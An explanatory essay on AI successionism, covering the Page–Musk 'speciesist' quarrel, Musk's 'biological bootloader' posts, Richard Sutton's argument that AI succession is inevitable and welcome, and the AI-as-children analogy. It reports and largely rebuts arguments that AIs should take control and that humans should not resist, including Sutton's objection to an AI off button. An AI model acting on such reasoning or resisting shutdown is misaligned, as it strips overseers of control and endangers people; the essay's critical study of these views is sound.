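# AI as humanity's children or successors: Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the debate over successionism

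## The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk, and what successionism means

Successionism is the view that it would be good for artificial intelligence to take over from humans as the beings that hold most power and shape the future, or at least that humans should not resist this. The takeover, called succession, need not mean extinction. Humans might live on in a world that AIs run, or they might die out. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial, error and reward), is the best-known researcher to defend the view in public. He argues that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it. Others add that AIs are humanity's offspring, or that preferring humans to AIs is "speciesism", a prejudice analogous to racism that gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

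The charge of speciesism became well known in this debate largely because of a quarrel between two friends, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk often used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto. At one of Musk's birthday parties, in 2013 or 2015, Page called him a speciesist for putting humans first. Nearly everything the public knows about the exchange comes from Musk, a friend of his, or guests at the party.

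### The accounts of the quarrel

The fullest account of Page's argument is in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark, who writes as a witness, recalls Page describing digital life as a natural stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and a welcome one. Page was almost sure that things would turn out well as long as people left digital minds free. Tegmark calls this "digital utopianism". He is not a neutral source. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, Musk is a personal friend of his and both an adviser and a large donor to his Future of Life Institute. Still, *Life 3.0* presents Page's view as a substantive position, and a friend of Musk's had little reason to make Page sound more thoughtful than he was.

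Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley. Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this sentimental and saw no reason why machine consciousness, if possible, would be worth any less. He accused Musk of being a "specist", and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Isaacson does not say who told him about the exchange. He had long private conversations with Musk about AI while writing the book, and the dialogue favors Musk.

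*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, gives a different date for the party: July 2015, at a wine-country resort, for Musk's 44th birthday. By this account, the two men argued for hours by a fire pit after dinner on the first night, while some of the more than 30 guests drew closer to listen. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist". The reporters spoke to two unnamed people who attended the party, so theirs is the only version known to draw on more than one person who was there.

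Both dates could be right, because the insult may have come up more than once. Isaacson describes Musk raising the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night talks with Page. If the insult came up only once, 2015 fits the other evidence better, because Page was still praising Musk in 2014. On stage that year, he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity (Fortune, 2023).

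The two-year gap affects whether the remark could have led to OpenAI's founding. On 28 April 2026 Musk told a federal jury in Oakland, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" He dated the conversation to 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit, and was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. The story that he set out to defend humanity against a careless Google helps his case. OpenAI's lawyer told the jurors that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, and pointed out that he now owned a competitor, xAI.

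Musk's testimony overstates the remark's importance. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to stop Google from buying the London AI laboratory DeepMind at the end of 2013, telling its co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and took his worries to President Obama in May 2015. If Page made the remark in July 2015, Musk was already trying to check Google, and if he made it in 2013, Musk waited two years before co-founding OpenAI. The insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but his motive either predated it or went beyond it.

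It is also unclear whether the insult ended the friendship. Musk has called it "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk also told Isaacson that Page broke with him because OpenAI had recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* repeats Musk's remark that "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me". By that account, the hire damaged the friendship at least as much as the argument over humanity's future did.

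Page did not respond when the Wall Street Journal asked him for comment for an essay on people who are calm about humanity being replaced. He is not known to have replied publicly to any of these accounts, so we have his view only in other people's paraphrase.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk has proudly accepted the insult. "Yes, I'm a specist, okay," he told Fox News. "You got me." But the way he talks about AI has changed, and in October 2026 several critics concluded that he had come to agree with Page.

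A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, hands over control and then has nothing more to do. Musk first applied the word to humanity on 3 August 2014, the date given in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", he wrote, as quoted by Quotewise, adding that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. On 5 October 2026, replying to a user who recalled how he had talked about the technology in 2014, Musk presented the role he had once feared as an achievement, writing that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

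*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humans are building a successor species.

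These readings go somewhat beyond what Musk wrote. In the post, he names one thing that would count as success but doesn't say what happens to the bootloader afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) also describes him as recasting his warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety. But the omission is odd for a man who once said that human consciousness must not go out, and the critics were reasonable to notice it.

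In a discussion of xAI's mission that Gizmodo reported, Musk said it was hard to imagine humans being in charge of AI if they had only 1% as much intelligence. He said people can give AI values that cause intelligence to spread through the universe. He expected humanity to keep expanding too, because an AI curious about the universe would want to see where humanity goes. Such curiosity would give people little protection, since a scientist can find a species fascinating and still keep only a few specimens.

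Musk came closest to a clarification in a long interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that machine intelligence may come to exceed all biological intelligence by a factor of millions, and that humans may be only its startup program, but that he is still on "Team Human". He hopes that superintelligent AI will watch over people. He suggests giving it the goal of maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, and he wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He also retells the break with Page, again presenting himself as the one who cared what happened to humans.

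### What counts as successionism

Whether Musk has become a successionist depends on which form of successionism one means. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, coined the term, and later writers have divided the view into two forms.

Control successionism is the view that AIs, not humans, should make the decisions that steer the future. Its mild form concerns institutions. For example, a person can believe that an AI nobody can bribe might run parts of a government better than a human bureaucracy, without being hostile to humans. Its strong form holds that humans should make no decisions about the world's future, and perhaps none even about their own lives.

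Experiential successionism is about whose experiences make the world matter. It holds that a world with AIs and no humans could be as good as ours or better. This is only a claim about what is possible, so someone might accept it and still think it monstrous to bring about such a world by killing everyone now alive, or by letting them dwindle away against their will. The view also depends on AIs having something that makes their existence valuable. In Isaacson's account, Page assumed this when he spoke of consciousness in a machine.

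A person can hold either view without the other. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as one in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs that then build a utopia for them. If that description is fair, the scenario endorses AI control but has humans survive. Judging by his December remarks, Musk holds a similar view, and nothing he has said commits him to a future without people. He expects AI to end up in charge, wants humans to flourish under it, and no longer talks about losing control as a defeat.

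Predicting succession is different from favouring it. In 2014 Musk thought that humans were probably a bootloader but hoped that they were not, which made him a pessimist rather than a successionist. Some positions fall in between. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, and objects only to people who would choose the successor when humans could have survived.

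Transhumanism aims to change humans through technology, by altering their biology, joining brains to computers or copying minds into software, so that any successors would be altered humans and not separate machines. Musk's brain-chip company, Neuralink, is a transhumanist project; he told the Oakland jury that its purpose was "AI-human symbiosis". Whether Page fits his usual description as the original successionist depends on the account. In Tegmark's and Isaacson's accounts, he welcomes digital beings that come after humans. In the Times account, he expects humans to merge with the machines, which is a transhumanist hope, though he then expects a contest that the best intelligence wins.

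Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to build AI as fast as possible. On its website, which Scott Alexander quotes in an essay read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2024), the movement describes technological and capitalist progress as inevitable, expresses "faith in the adaptation process" and disclaims any affinity for biological humans. That is closer to indifference than to a wish for succession. Some people in the movement are successionists, but others could want fast progress because they expect it to make humans rich and healthy.

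### Torres's objection to the label

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's hopes for a posthuman future, thinks that drawing these lines too neatly spares some people criticism they deserve. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) is a reply to recent articles, including one by Sigal Samuel that defined AI successionists as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres objects that many people who reject that idea also want posthuman beings to take over from biological humans, but want those beings to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres compares the AI-successionist plan to releasing an invasive species on an island. In the other plan, part of the native species changes into something else and takes control, and the rest of humanity might fare no better than under the first.

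Torres breaks the wider outlook into two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then let it replace humanity. Some people accept the new species but reject the replacement, a position that Torres calls the "coexistence view" and considers hopeless. Torres argues that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless in a world run by far more capable beings and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes.

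Torres is right that transhumanism can end with no biological humans left, and a debate confined to AI successors would miss that. Torres's examples are weaker. One is Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and who signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for later digitization. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, while warning that they carry risks. Neither man says in these passages that biological humans should disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly. Torres links their views to that outcome by predicting that coexistence would fail. The prediction may be right, but someone who does not share it has not endorsed the disappearance of biological humans.

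### How many people hold the view

No published survey appears to have measured how many AI researchers or members of the public hold successionist views, so every figure in circulation is an impression. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told David A. Price for a Wall Street Journal essay that believers are few but hold very influential positions. Price's essay calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". He had been used to two camps, the optimists who expect to align AI with human interests and the doomers who want a halt. Then he met a "third type of person, asking, what's the big deal, anyway?", as quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

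*Why I am not a successionist* gives a much higher estimate for the AI safety community. Its author's impression is that a large fraction would accept humanity's replacement by a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI. The two estimates may not conflict, because Lanier was talking about people who already hold the belief, while the essay also includes people who would accept replacement only if the AI met that demanding condition. Torres asserts that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligent AI or digital posthumans to take over. This is very likely true of most people, but Torres offers no poll, and a poll would have to distinguish between AI governing people and replacing them.

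The view has at least a small following. In September 2025, an invitation-only symposium in New York discussed the "Worthy Successor", the writer and entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's name for an AI so valuable that humans should want it to take over. Not all the speakers agreed with the idea. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with one of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, protesting that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

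## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and welcome

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for founding modern reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning while it operates and uses no more power than a human brain, roughly 20 watts (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

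Unlike Page, Sutton has argued for his view publicly, and for more than ten years. In a 2015 talk quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a Jacobin cover story, he asked his listeners to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". In *The Future of AI* (Sutton, 2016), the abstract of a lecture in Vancouver, he wrote that artificial superintelligences were not imminent but might well arrive within our lifetimes.

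By 2023 Sutton was giving whole talks on the subject. In Toronto that June, he questioned whether AIs should always have human goals. He proposed treating some of them more like citizens than tools, but not systems such as self-driving cars. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. In July he gave a keynote on AI succession at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

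Sutton made the full argument in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He returned to the same themes in *The future of AI* (Sutton 2026), a talk on 10 February at IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA. In 2015 he had been offering consolation for a disaster, but in this talk he told the audience to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

### The four premises

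In the interview with Patel, the argument that succession must come has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

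Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if people with computers in their heads ended up running the world, which many transhumanists would call a human future. He gives no date or mechanism, leaves open whether ordinary humans survive, and says plainly that the possible outcomes include bad ones. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion but spent the rest of the conversation worrying about what kind of succession it would be.

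The premise about government is true as a description of world politics. But Sutton needs it to show that nobody will stop the research, and countries can all forbid the same thing without agreeing on much else. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns that AI could drive humanity extinct, mentions human cloning as a precedent in his interview with Lovely, published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. The precedent is imperfect, because cloning people offers no great commercial or military advantage and superintelligence might offer both. Bengio admits that Western laws would not bind China or Russia, so he proposes a club of countries that trade freely with one another and raise barriers against any country that ignores the safety rules. That might fail, but for succession to be inevitable, every such scheme must fail for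 as long as the research takes. Sutton himself told an audience in Singapore in June 2025 that superintelligent agents were several decades away, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports.

In the same lecture he urged people to "resist the calls for centralized control". He has reasons that do not depend on succession, namely that central authorities may abuse their power or slow everything down. Still, he would not need to defend the lack of global control if it were certain to last.

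The claim that researchers will eventually work out intelligence is easier to believe, though Sutton acknowledges that his own approach has far to go. He proposes OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent that sets itself small problems and learns by trying to solve them, much as a baby does with a new toy. It requires a neural network that can keep learning without forgetting what it knows or losing its capacity to learn. Sutton said at MIT in May 2026 that the field has needed such a network for 40 years and "we don't have it yet", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

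Sutton's prediction may not depend on people understanding the AI they build. He considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a dead end, but their makers have built very capable systems without understanding in detail how they work. Someone might build a superintelligence in the same way. The prediction could then still hold, but Sutton's case for welcoming succession would be weaker, because it depends on people understanding what they make.

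Most of Sutton's critics agree that AI can go beyond the human level. A 2023 position paper that Bengio co-wrote found "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop there. Patel gave Sutton the example of AlphaGo, which could beat any human at the board game Go but would lose every time to its successor, AlphaZero. But the example shows only that researchers could go further. Whether they will depends on whether anyone stops them, so the third premise is no more certain than the first.

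The weakest premise is that the most intelligent beings gain power. It holds poorly among humans, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton himself remarked to Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that group includes plenty of brilliant people. The premise seems to hold better between species, since humans decide what happens to chimpanzees.

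David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, describes a more convincing mechanism in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. If AIs did all the useful work, most people would lose that protection. Their power might go to the AIs or to the governments and companies that owned them. Which of these happened would depend largely on whether people gave AIs their own goals and the legal standing to pursue them. Sutton has recommended something close to that since at least 2023.

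The argument makes succession plausible, perhaps even likely over a long enough period, but not inevitable, because two of its premises depend on decisions that people have not yet made. The participants in the Toronto session seem to have reached a similar view. According to Rifat, they agreed that technology often appears to follow an inevitable path, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter.

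### Why Sutton thinks succession is good

Sutton argues separately that succession should be welcomed, beginning with the history of the universe. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He calls the emergence of designed beings one of the universe's four great stages and thinks people should be proud to bring it about.

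Sutton argues that the new stage differs from earlier ones because it moves from replication to design. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Designers understand what they design, so they can change it deliberately and much faster. Eventually AIs would design other AIs, and replication might play no part.

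This distinction fits the technology badly. Engineers design how a neural network learns, but the network's abilities emerge from training. Connor Leahy, an AI developer, told Lovely that the work was more like "poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code. Sutton's own design would not change this much. At MIT he said that the core of an intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code, and that the agent should then *grow* its knowledge and concepts in an open-ended way. Its makers would understand the code, but they might understand the resulting mind no better than parents understand a child's.

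Sutton also argues from humanity's record. He told Patel that people who think the present situation is good will be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks it is "pretty bad" and so is open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what would come next before supporting it. He added that counting AI successors as part of humanity would not be enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody should want to hand them the future. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled because "we are here first". He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way.

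That last charge applies at least as well to the people building superintelligence, since everyone else will have to live with the result if they succeed. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", a principle that would restrain these builders. In the few polls on the question by early 2024, strong majorities in the United States and Britain said they did not want AI at or beyond the human level, according to Lovely. Taken seriously, Sutton's principle would give these people some right to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with telling them not to resist.

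Sutton's remaining argument is political. He thinks that AI politics mirrors human politics, and that in both, people should prefer decentralized cooperation to control based on fear. In Singapore he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that many calls for safety are really calls for central control. He added that if AIs behave badly, the remedy is to change their world so that cooperating makes sense for them. He is right that a body powerful enough to police all AI research would itself be dangerous, but many safety rules don't require such a body. Bengio compares them to the protocols that engineers follow to keep a bridge from falling down.

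### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

In the interview with Patel, Sutton mostly separates his prediction of succession from his enthusiasm for it. He combines them in one sentence of the abstract for the UCLA talk, where he says that people can see AI as a step the universe was bound to take, "in which case it should be embraced".

Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it or take pride in it. Every person alive today will die, and hardly anyone thinks this a reason to embrace death. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that people cannot work out what they ought to want from what is or will be, unless they add a premise about value. Sutton's might be that each new stage of the universe is better than the one before. But if that were true, succession would be worth pursuing even if people could easily avoid it, and its inevitability would add nothing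 to the argument. Inevitability matters only because, if nobody can prevent succession, people should stop trying to and put their effort into shaping it, which is close to what Patel wants to do.

Sutton's stages of the universe cannot supply the missing premise either. In Vox, Sigal Samuel and the philosopher Shannon Vallor both object to reading a purpose into the universe. Dust did not form stars in order to make planets, and most planets, as far as anyone knows, have never had life. The sequence looks like progress because Sutton picks the events that led to AI and leaves out the rest. A different choice of events could end with the stars burning out. Even if the sequence had a direction, people would still have to ask whether they liked it.

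In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore also finds it odd that people who talk this way treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet see being that stepping stone as a grand cosmic role. If the universe assigns no roles, humanity has no duty to produce a successor.

### Extinction and coexistence

Sutton does not say he wants humans to die out. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he told Lovely. He said humanity's light, its understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that there was nothing sacred about humankind and that most species go extinct. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now but may not always be, and that their disappearance would be OK if they really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it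 could".

The last remark is conditional, and headlines about AI leaders hoping for extinction omit the condition. Even so, it is a remarkable thing to accept, because it assumes that a universe can be better in a way that outweighs the lives of everyone in it who would rather go on living. The remark to Lovely also assumes that AIs would be conscious, since otherwise the consciousness he wants to preserve would end. Given that assumption, Sutton is an experiential successionist, and his advice not to resist also makes him a control successionist.

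When Lovely asked him about Page and Sutton, Bengio said such ideas gave him "the creeps". He feared that somebody would build machines that pursue their own goals rather than people's, which he called "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought it should be a crime to work towards AIs that could overpower humans and are self-interested by design. He objected to the risk and did not try to refute the cosmic argument. His objection holds even if some successors would be wonderful, because nobody yet knows how to make sure of building one.

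When the discussion in Vox turned to whether the less intelligent should simply accept losing, Sutton appealed to coexistence, much as he had in Toronto, where he argued that people with different goals live together peacefully, so humans and AIs could too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with him there, said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said that he wanted to avoid dominance. The historical claim is hard to defend, because humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, as Lovely notes, and mostly by accident. A superintelligence could likewise crowd people out without hating them.

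Sutton's fourth premise, that the most intelligent beings will steadily gain resources and power, makes his hope for peaceful coexistence harder to sustain. Humans coexist peacefully in good part because they need one another and can hurt one another. If the premise is right, humans will in time have little to offer AIs and little to threaten them with. Coexistence would then last only as long as the AIs wanted it to, which makes their values decisive, yet Sutton objects to attempts to control them.

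### Resignation among AI builders

Some people who build AI share Sutton's prediction but not his enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of one of the big AI laboratories, who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all went well. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he thought that nobody could stop superintelligence any longer and saw no other future for humanity. He at least preferred it to what he feared most, that everyone might die.

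Teslo soon found that this way of thinking was common. Many people in the city think one of the better outcomes is "handover", in which humans survive in comfort while an AI directs their civilization. Few welcome extinction, though Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. These are one newcomer's impressions, and Teslo warns that working close to a technology does not make people good at predicting its effects.

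Like Sutton, the laboratory employee believes that succession is coming, but he wishes it were not, much as Musk did in 2014. People who build AI, whether they welcome succession or regret it, are among those best placed to slow it down. When they decide that nobody can stop it and carry on building, they help to make their prediction come true. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into this, and has found no satisfying answer.

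## Whether AIs are like our children

People who welcome succession often compare it to children taking over from their aging parents, which hardly anyone calls a catastrophe. If AIs are humanity's children, handing them the world might be no worse. Much of Sutton's case for being proud of succession depends on this comparison, though his four-step argument that succession is inevitable does not.

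### From the child machine to "mind children"

The comparison began as an engineering idea. In the paper that proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

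Turing proposed that an experimenter build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, but it would go faster because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause and fix it. Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment signals to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, works on the same principle. Turing experimented with a simple child machine, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

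Turing hoped that machines would one day compete with people in every intellectual field, but he did not suggest that they should inherit anything. In his proposal, the experimenter also replaces child machines that learn badly, and it would be wrong to treat a child that way.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants because people pass on culture as well as genes. People keep this growing body of culture in their heads, in libraries and increasingly in computers. It depends on human beings for now, but once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, it can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec calls this a new "genetic takeover". He borrowed the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began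 as clay crystals and that organic molecules later displaced them completely.

In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec wrote that he had "cheerfully" concluded that humanity was in its last century. He said elsewhere that he was less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form", as quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

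Sam Altman also used the language of descent, writing in *The Merge* (2017) that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", but it did not reassure him. He guessed that people would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He preferred the merge because he expected two species that both wanted to dominate the planet to come into conflict. He ended by calling for worldwide coordination.

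### Sutton's comparisons

Sutton told the Wall Street Journal that AIs differ from other inventions because they are analogous to children. He asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints the passage in which he complained that people simply assume they should be able to control AIs. Kulveit quotes another version of the comparison, in which Sutton says that parents guide and teach their children, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings".

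In his interview with Patel, Sutton was less definite. He said it was "our choice" whether to call AIs our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to say they are not us and be horrified. He also found it strange that anything people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

He is right in one respect, because adoptive parents choose to treat a child as their own, and that choice creates a real family with real duties. But they choose only for their own household, and nobody has the authority to adopt AIs on behalf of all humanity. Calling AIs our offspring also doesn't change how they behave. If the label is optional, people need some other reason to trust AIs with the future before they apply it, and once they have that reason, the label adds little.

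In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Sutton described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project of his nonprofit Openmind and the sensor maker Tashan Technology. He wants people to see robots as individuals with the potential to grow, and to nurture them until their minds mature and they can join human society and serve it. The aim of service is odd, because Sutton has said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and few parents today raise a child to serve them.

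The robot kindergarten in Beijing opened on 1 September. Xiong (2026), in *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing*, describes about ten robots running, walking and waving in a former steelworks, though human operators steered them by remote control for the media tour. The plan is for robots to keep learning from their mistakes after they start work, whereas most of today's robots stop learning once their training ends. This requires bodies that can survive falling over. Kris De Asis, a researcher at Openmind, said that a small spider-like robot with no prior training had learned to walk forward in about 40 minutes, but he did not know how long a more capable robot would need to learn general skills. "Kindergarten" is a fair name for the method, since small children also learn to walk by falling, but the similarity doesn't settle whether the robots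 are anyone's children.

### Where the comparison holds

Parenthood combines several things that usually go together in a human family and may come apart with AI.

| Feature | Parents and children | Humans and AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the child to exist | Usually two people, for their own family | A few laboratories, with effects on everyone |
| Resemblance | Shared genes, similar bodies and emotions, much of a culture | Language and knowledge, if the AI learns from human writing |
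| Upbringing | Parents shape a nature they did not choose | Developers also choose what the AI is rewarded for, and can copy the result |
| Letting go | Slow, and into a society of equals | Possibly fast, and perhaps with no equals to hold the AI in check |
| Inheritance | Children take over as their parents age and die | AIs could take over while people and their children are still alive |
| Parents living on | Normal, often for decades | Possible, but nobody knows how to guarantee it |

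AIs are like children in that humans cause them to exist. But calling them "our children" suggests that everybody decided to create them, when a few companies did. Millions of people contributed a little to today's language models by writing things that developers later used for training, mostly without asking, but it would be a stretch to call these people parents.

Resemblance is a particular problem for Sutton. In Moravec's account, machines are our heirs because they carry human culture forward. Language models fit that description fairly well, but Sutton thinks they are a dead end because they mimic people. In a talk in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, reported by ScienceNet, he said researchers should stop building human discoveries into AI and let it find things out for itself, as a baby does, from its actions, its observations and a reward signal. He would leave out even three-dimensional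 space and the laws of physics, which he regards as details of one particular world.

An AI like that might pick up human culture by living among people, since babies are born without culture too. But babies are born able to feel fear and loneliness and to grow attached to whoever looks after them. They mature into adults who feel much the same things as their parents. A machine that starts with only a reward signal has none of this unless somebody builds it in. If Sutton's research succeeds, it could produce successors that have less in common with us than the chatbots he dismisses.

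Sutton's theory of learning also leaves little room for upbringing. He told Patel that infants learn by trial and error, that nobody trains them, and that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. Patel answered that children copy their mothers' speech. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Such copying may matter little in explaining how a squirrel gets about, but passing on skills is a large part of what human parents do, and Sutton relies on it when he says that we guide and teach our children.

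AI developers have more control than parents in some ways and less in others. They decide what the machine will find rewarding, which no parent can do, so they bear more responsibility for how it turns out. They can also transfer what one robot learns to others, as De Asis pointed out, so a good upbringing needs to happen only once, though a bad one could spread just as easily. Sutton described to Patel a related danger that human parents don't face. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different things and then absorb what they bring back. The new material might contain viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton warned that "you can lose your mind this way".

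The comparison is weakest on inheritance. Parents die whether or not they have children, and their children do not normally cause it. Generations also overlap, and many grown children look after their parents in old age. Sutton told Yicai that robots will have a key role in caring for the elderly, which would make AIs appealingly like dutiful children. But he also told the Journal that humanity's disappearance might be OK if humans were holding the universe back. A family continues as new people replace old ones, whereas no human family would continue if AIs replaced everyone.

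### The off button

Most parents would be horrified by an off button for their child, because switching off a child means killing it. Switching off an AI may be much less drastic. Its developers can save the program and run it again, so switching it off might be closer to giving a child an anesthetic. If the AI isn't conscious, the button harms nobody. Sutton's question is persuasive because it relies on the assumption that switching off an AI, like switching off a child, would kill someone.

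Parents can also do without an off button. They can pick up a toddler who is having a tantrum. By the time children are strong enough to do serious harm, they live among millions of adults about as strong as they are. If they threaten someone, the police can arrest them and a court can lock them up, whatever their parents think. People who want an off button for a very capable AI want it as a substitute for the police and courts, in case the AI can evade or overpower them. Sutton should take that possibility seriously, since he believes that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

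Still, he has a point about careless use of the button. Courts restrain people under public rules, and the accused can answer the charge and appeal. A company that could erase a conscious AI for being inconvenient would have a power that no decent society gives to parents. If AIs may be conscious, there should be rules about who can shut one down and for what reasons, and developers should probably keep a copy. Developers could follow such rules and still keep the button, since even very permissive parents would want somebody to stop a grown son on his way to commit a massacre.

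### Patel's replies

Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human to challenge the idea that kinship is enough. He asked Sutton to set AI aside and consider only future humans, who will probably be more numerous and more capable than people today. Some of those futures would be alarming too. Sutton asked whether Patel meant something like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. The example is unfortunate because modern humans are not mainly descended from Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans moved into their territory and survive only as a small share of some people's DNA.

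Patel then used the comparison himself. He said it would be wrong for parents to plan a child's life in detail, deciding that a son will become president or a daughter will run Intel. But they can reasonably give their children sound values, so that they behave well if they ever become powerful. He suggested doing the same for AI. When Sutton questioned the word "prosocial", Patel settled for "high integrity", by which he meant being honest and refusing to help with harmful requests.

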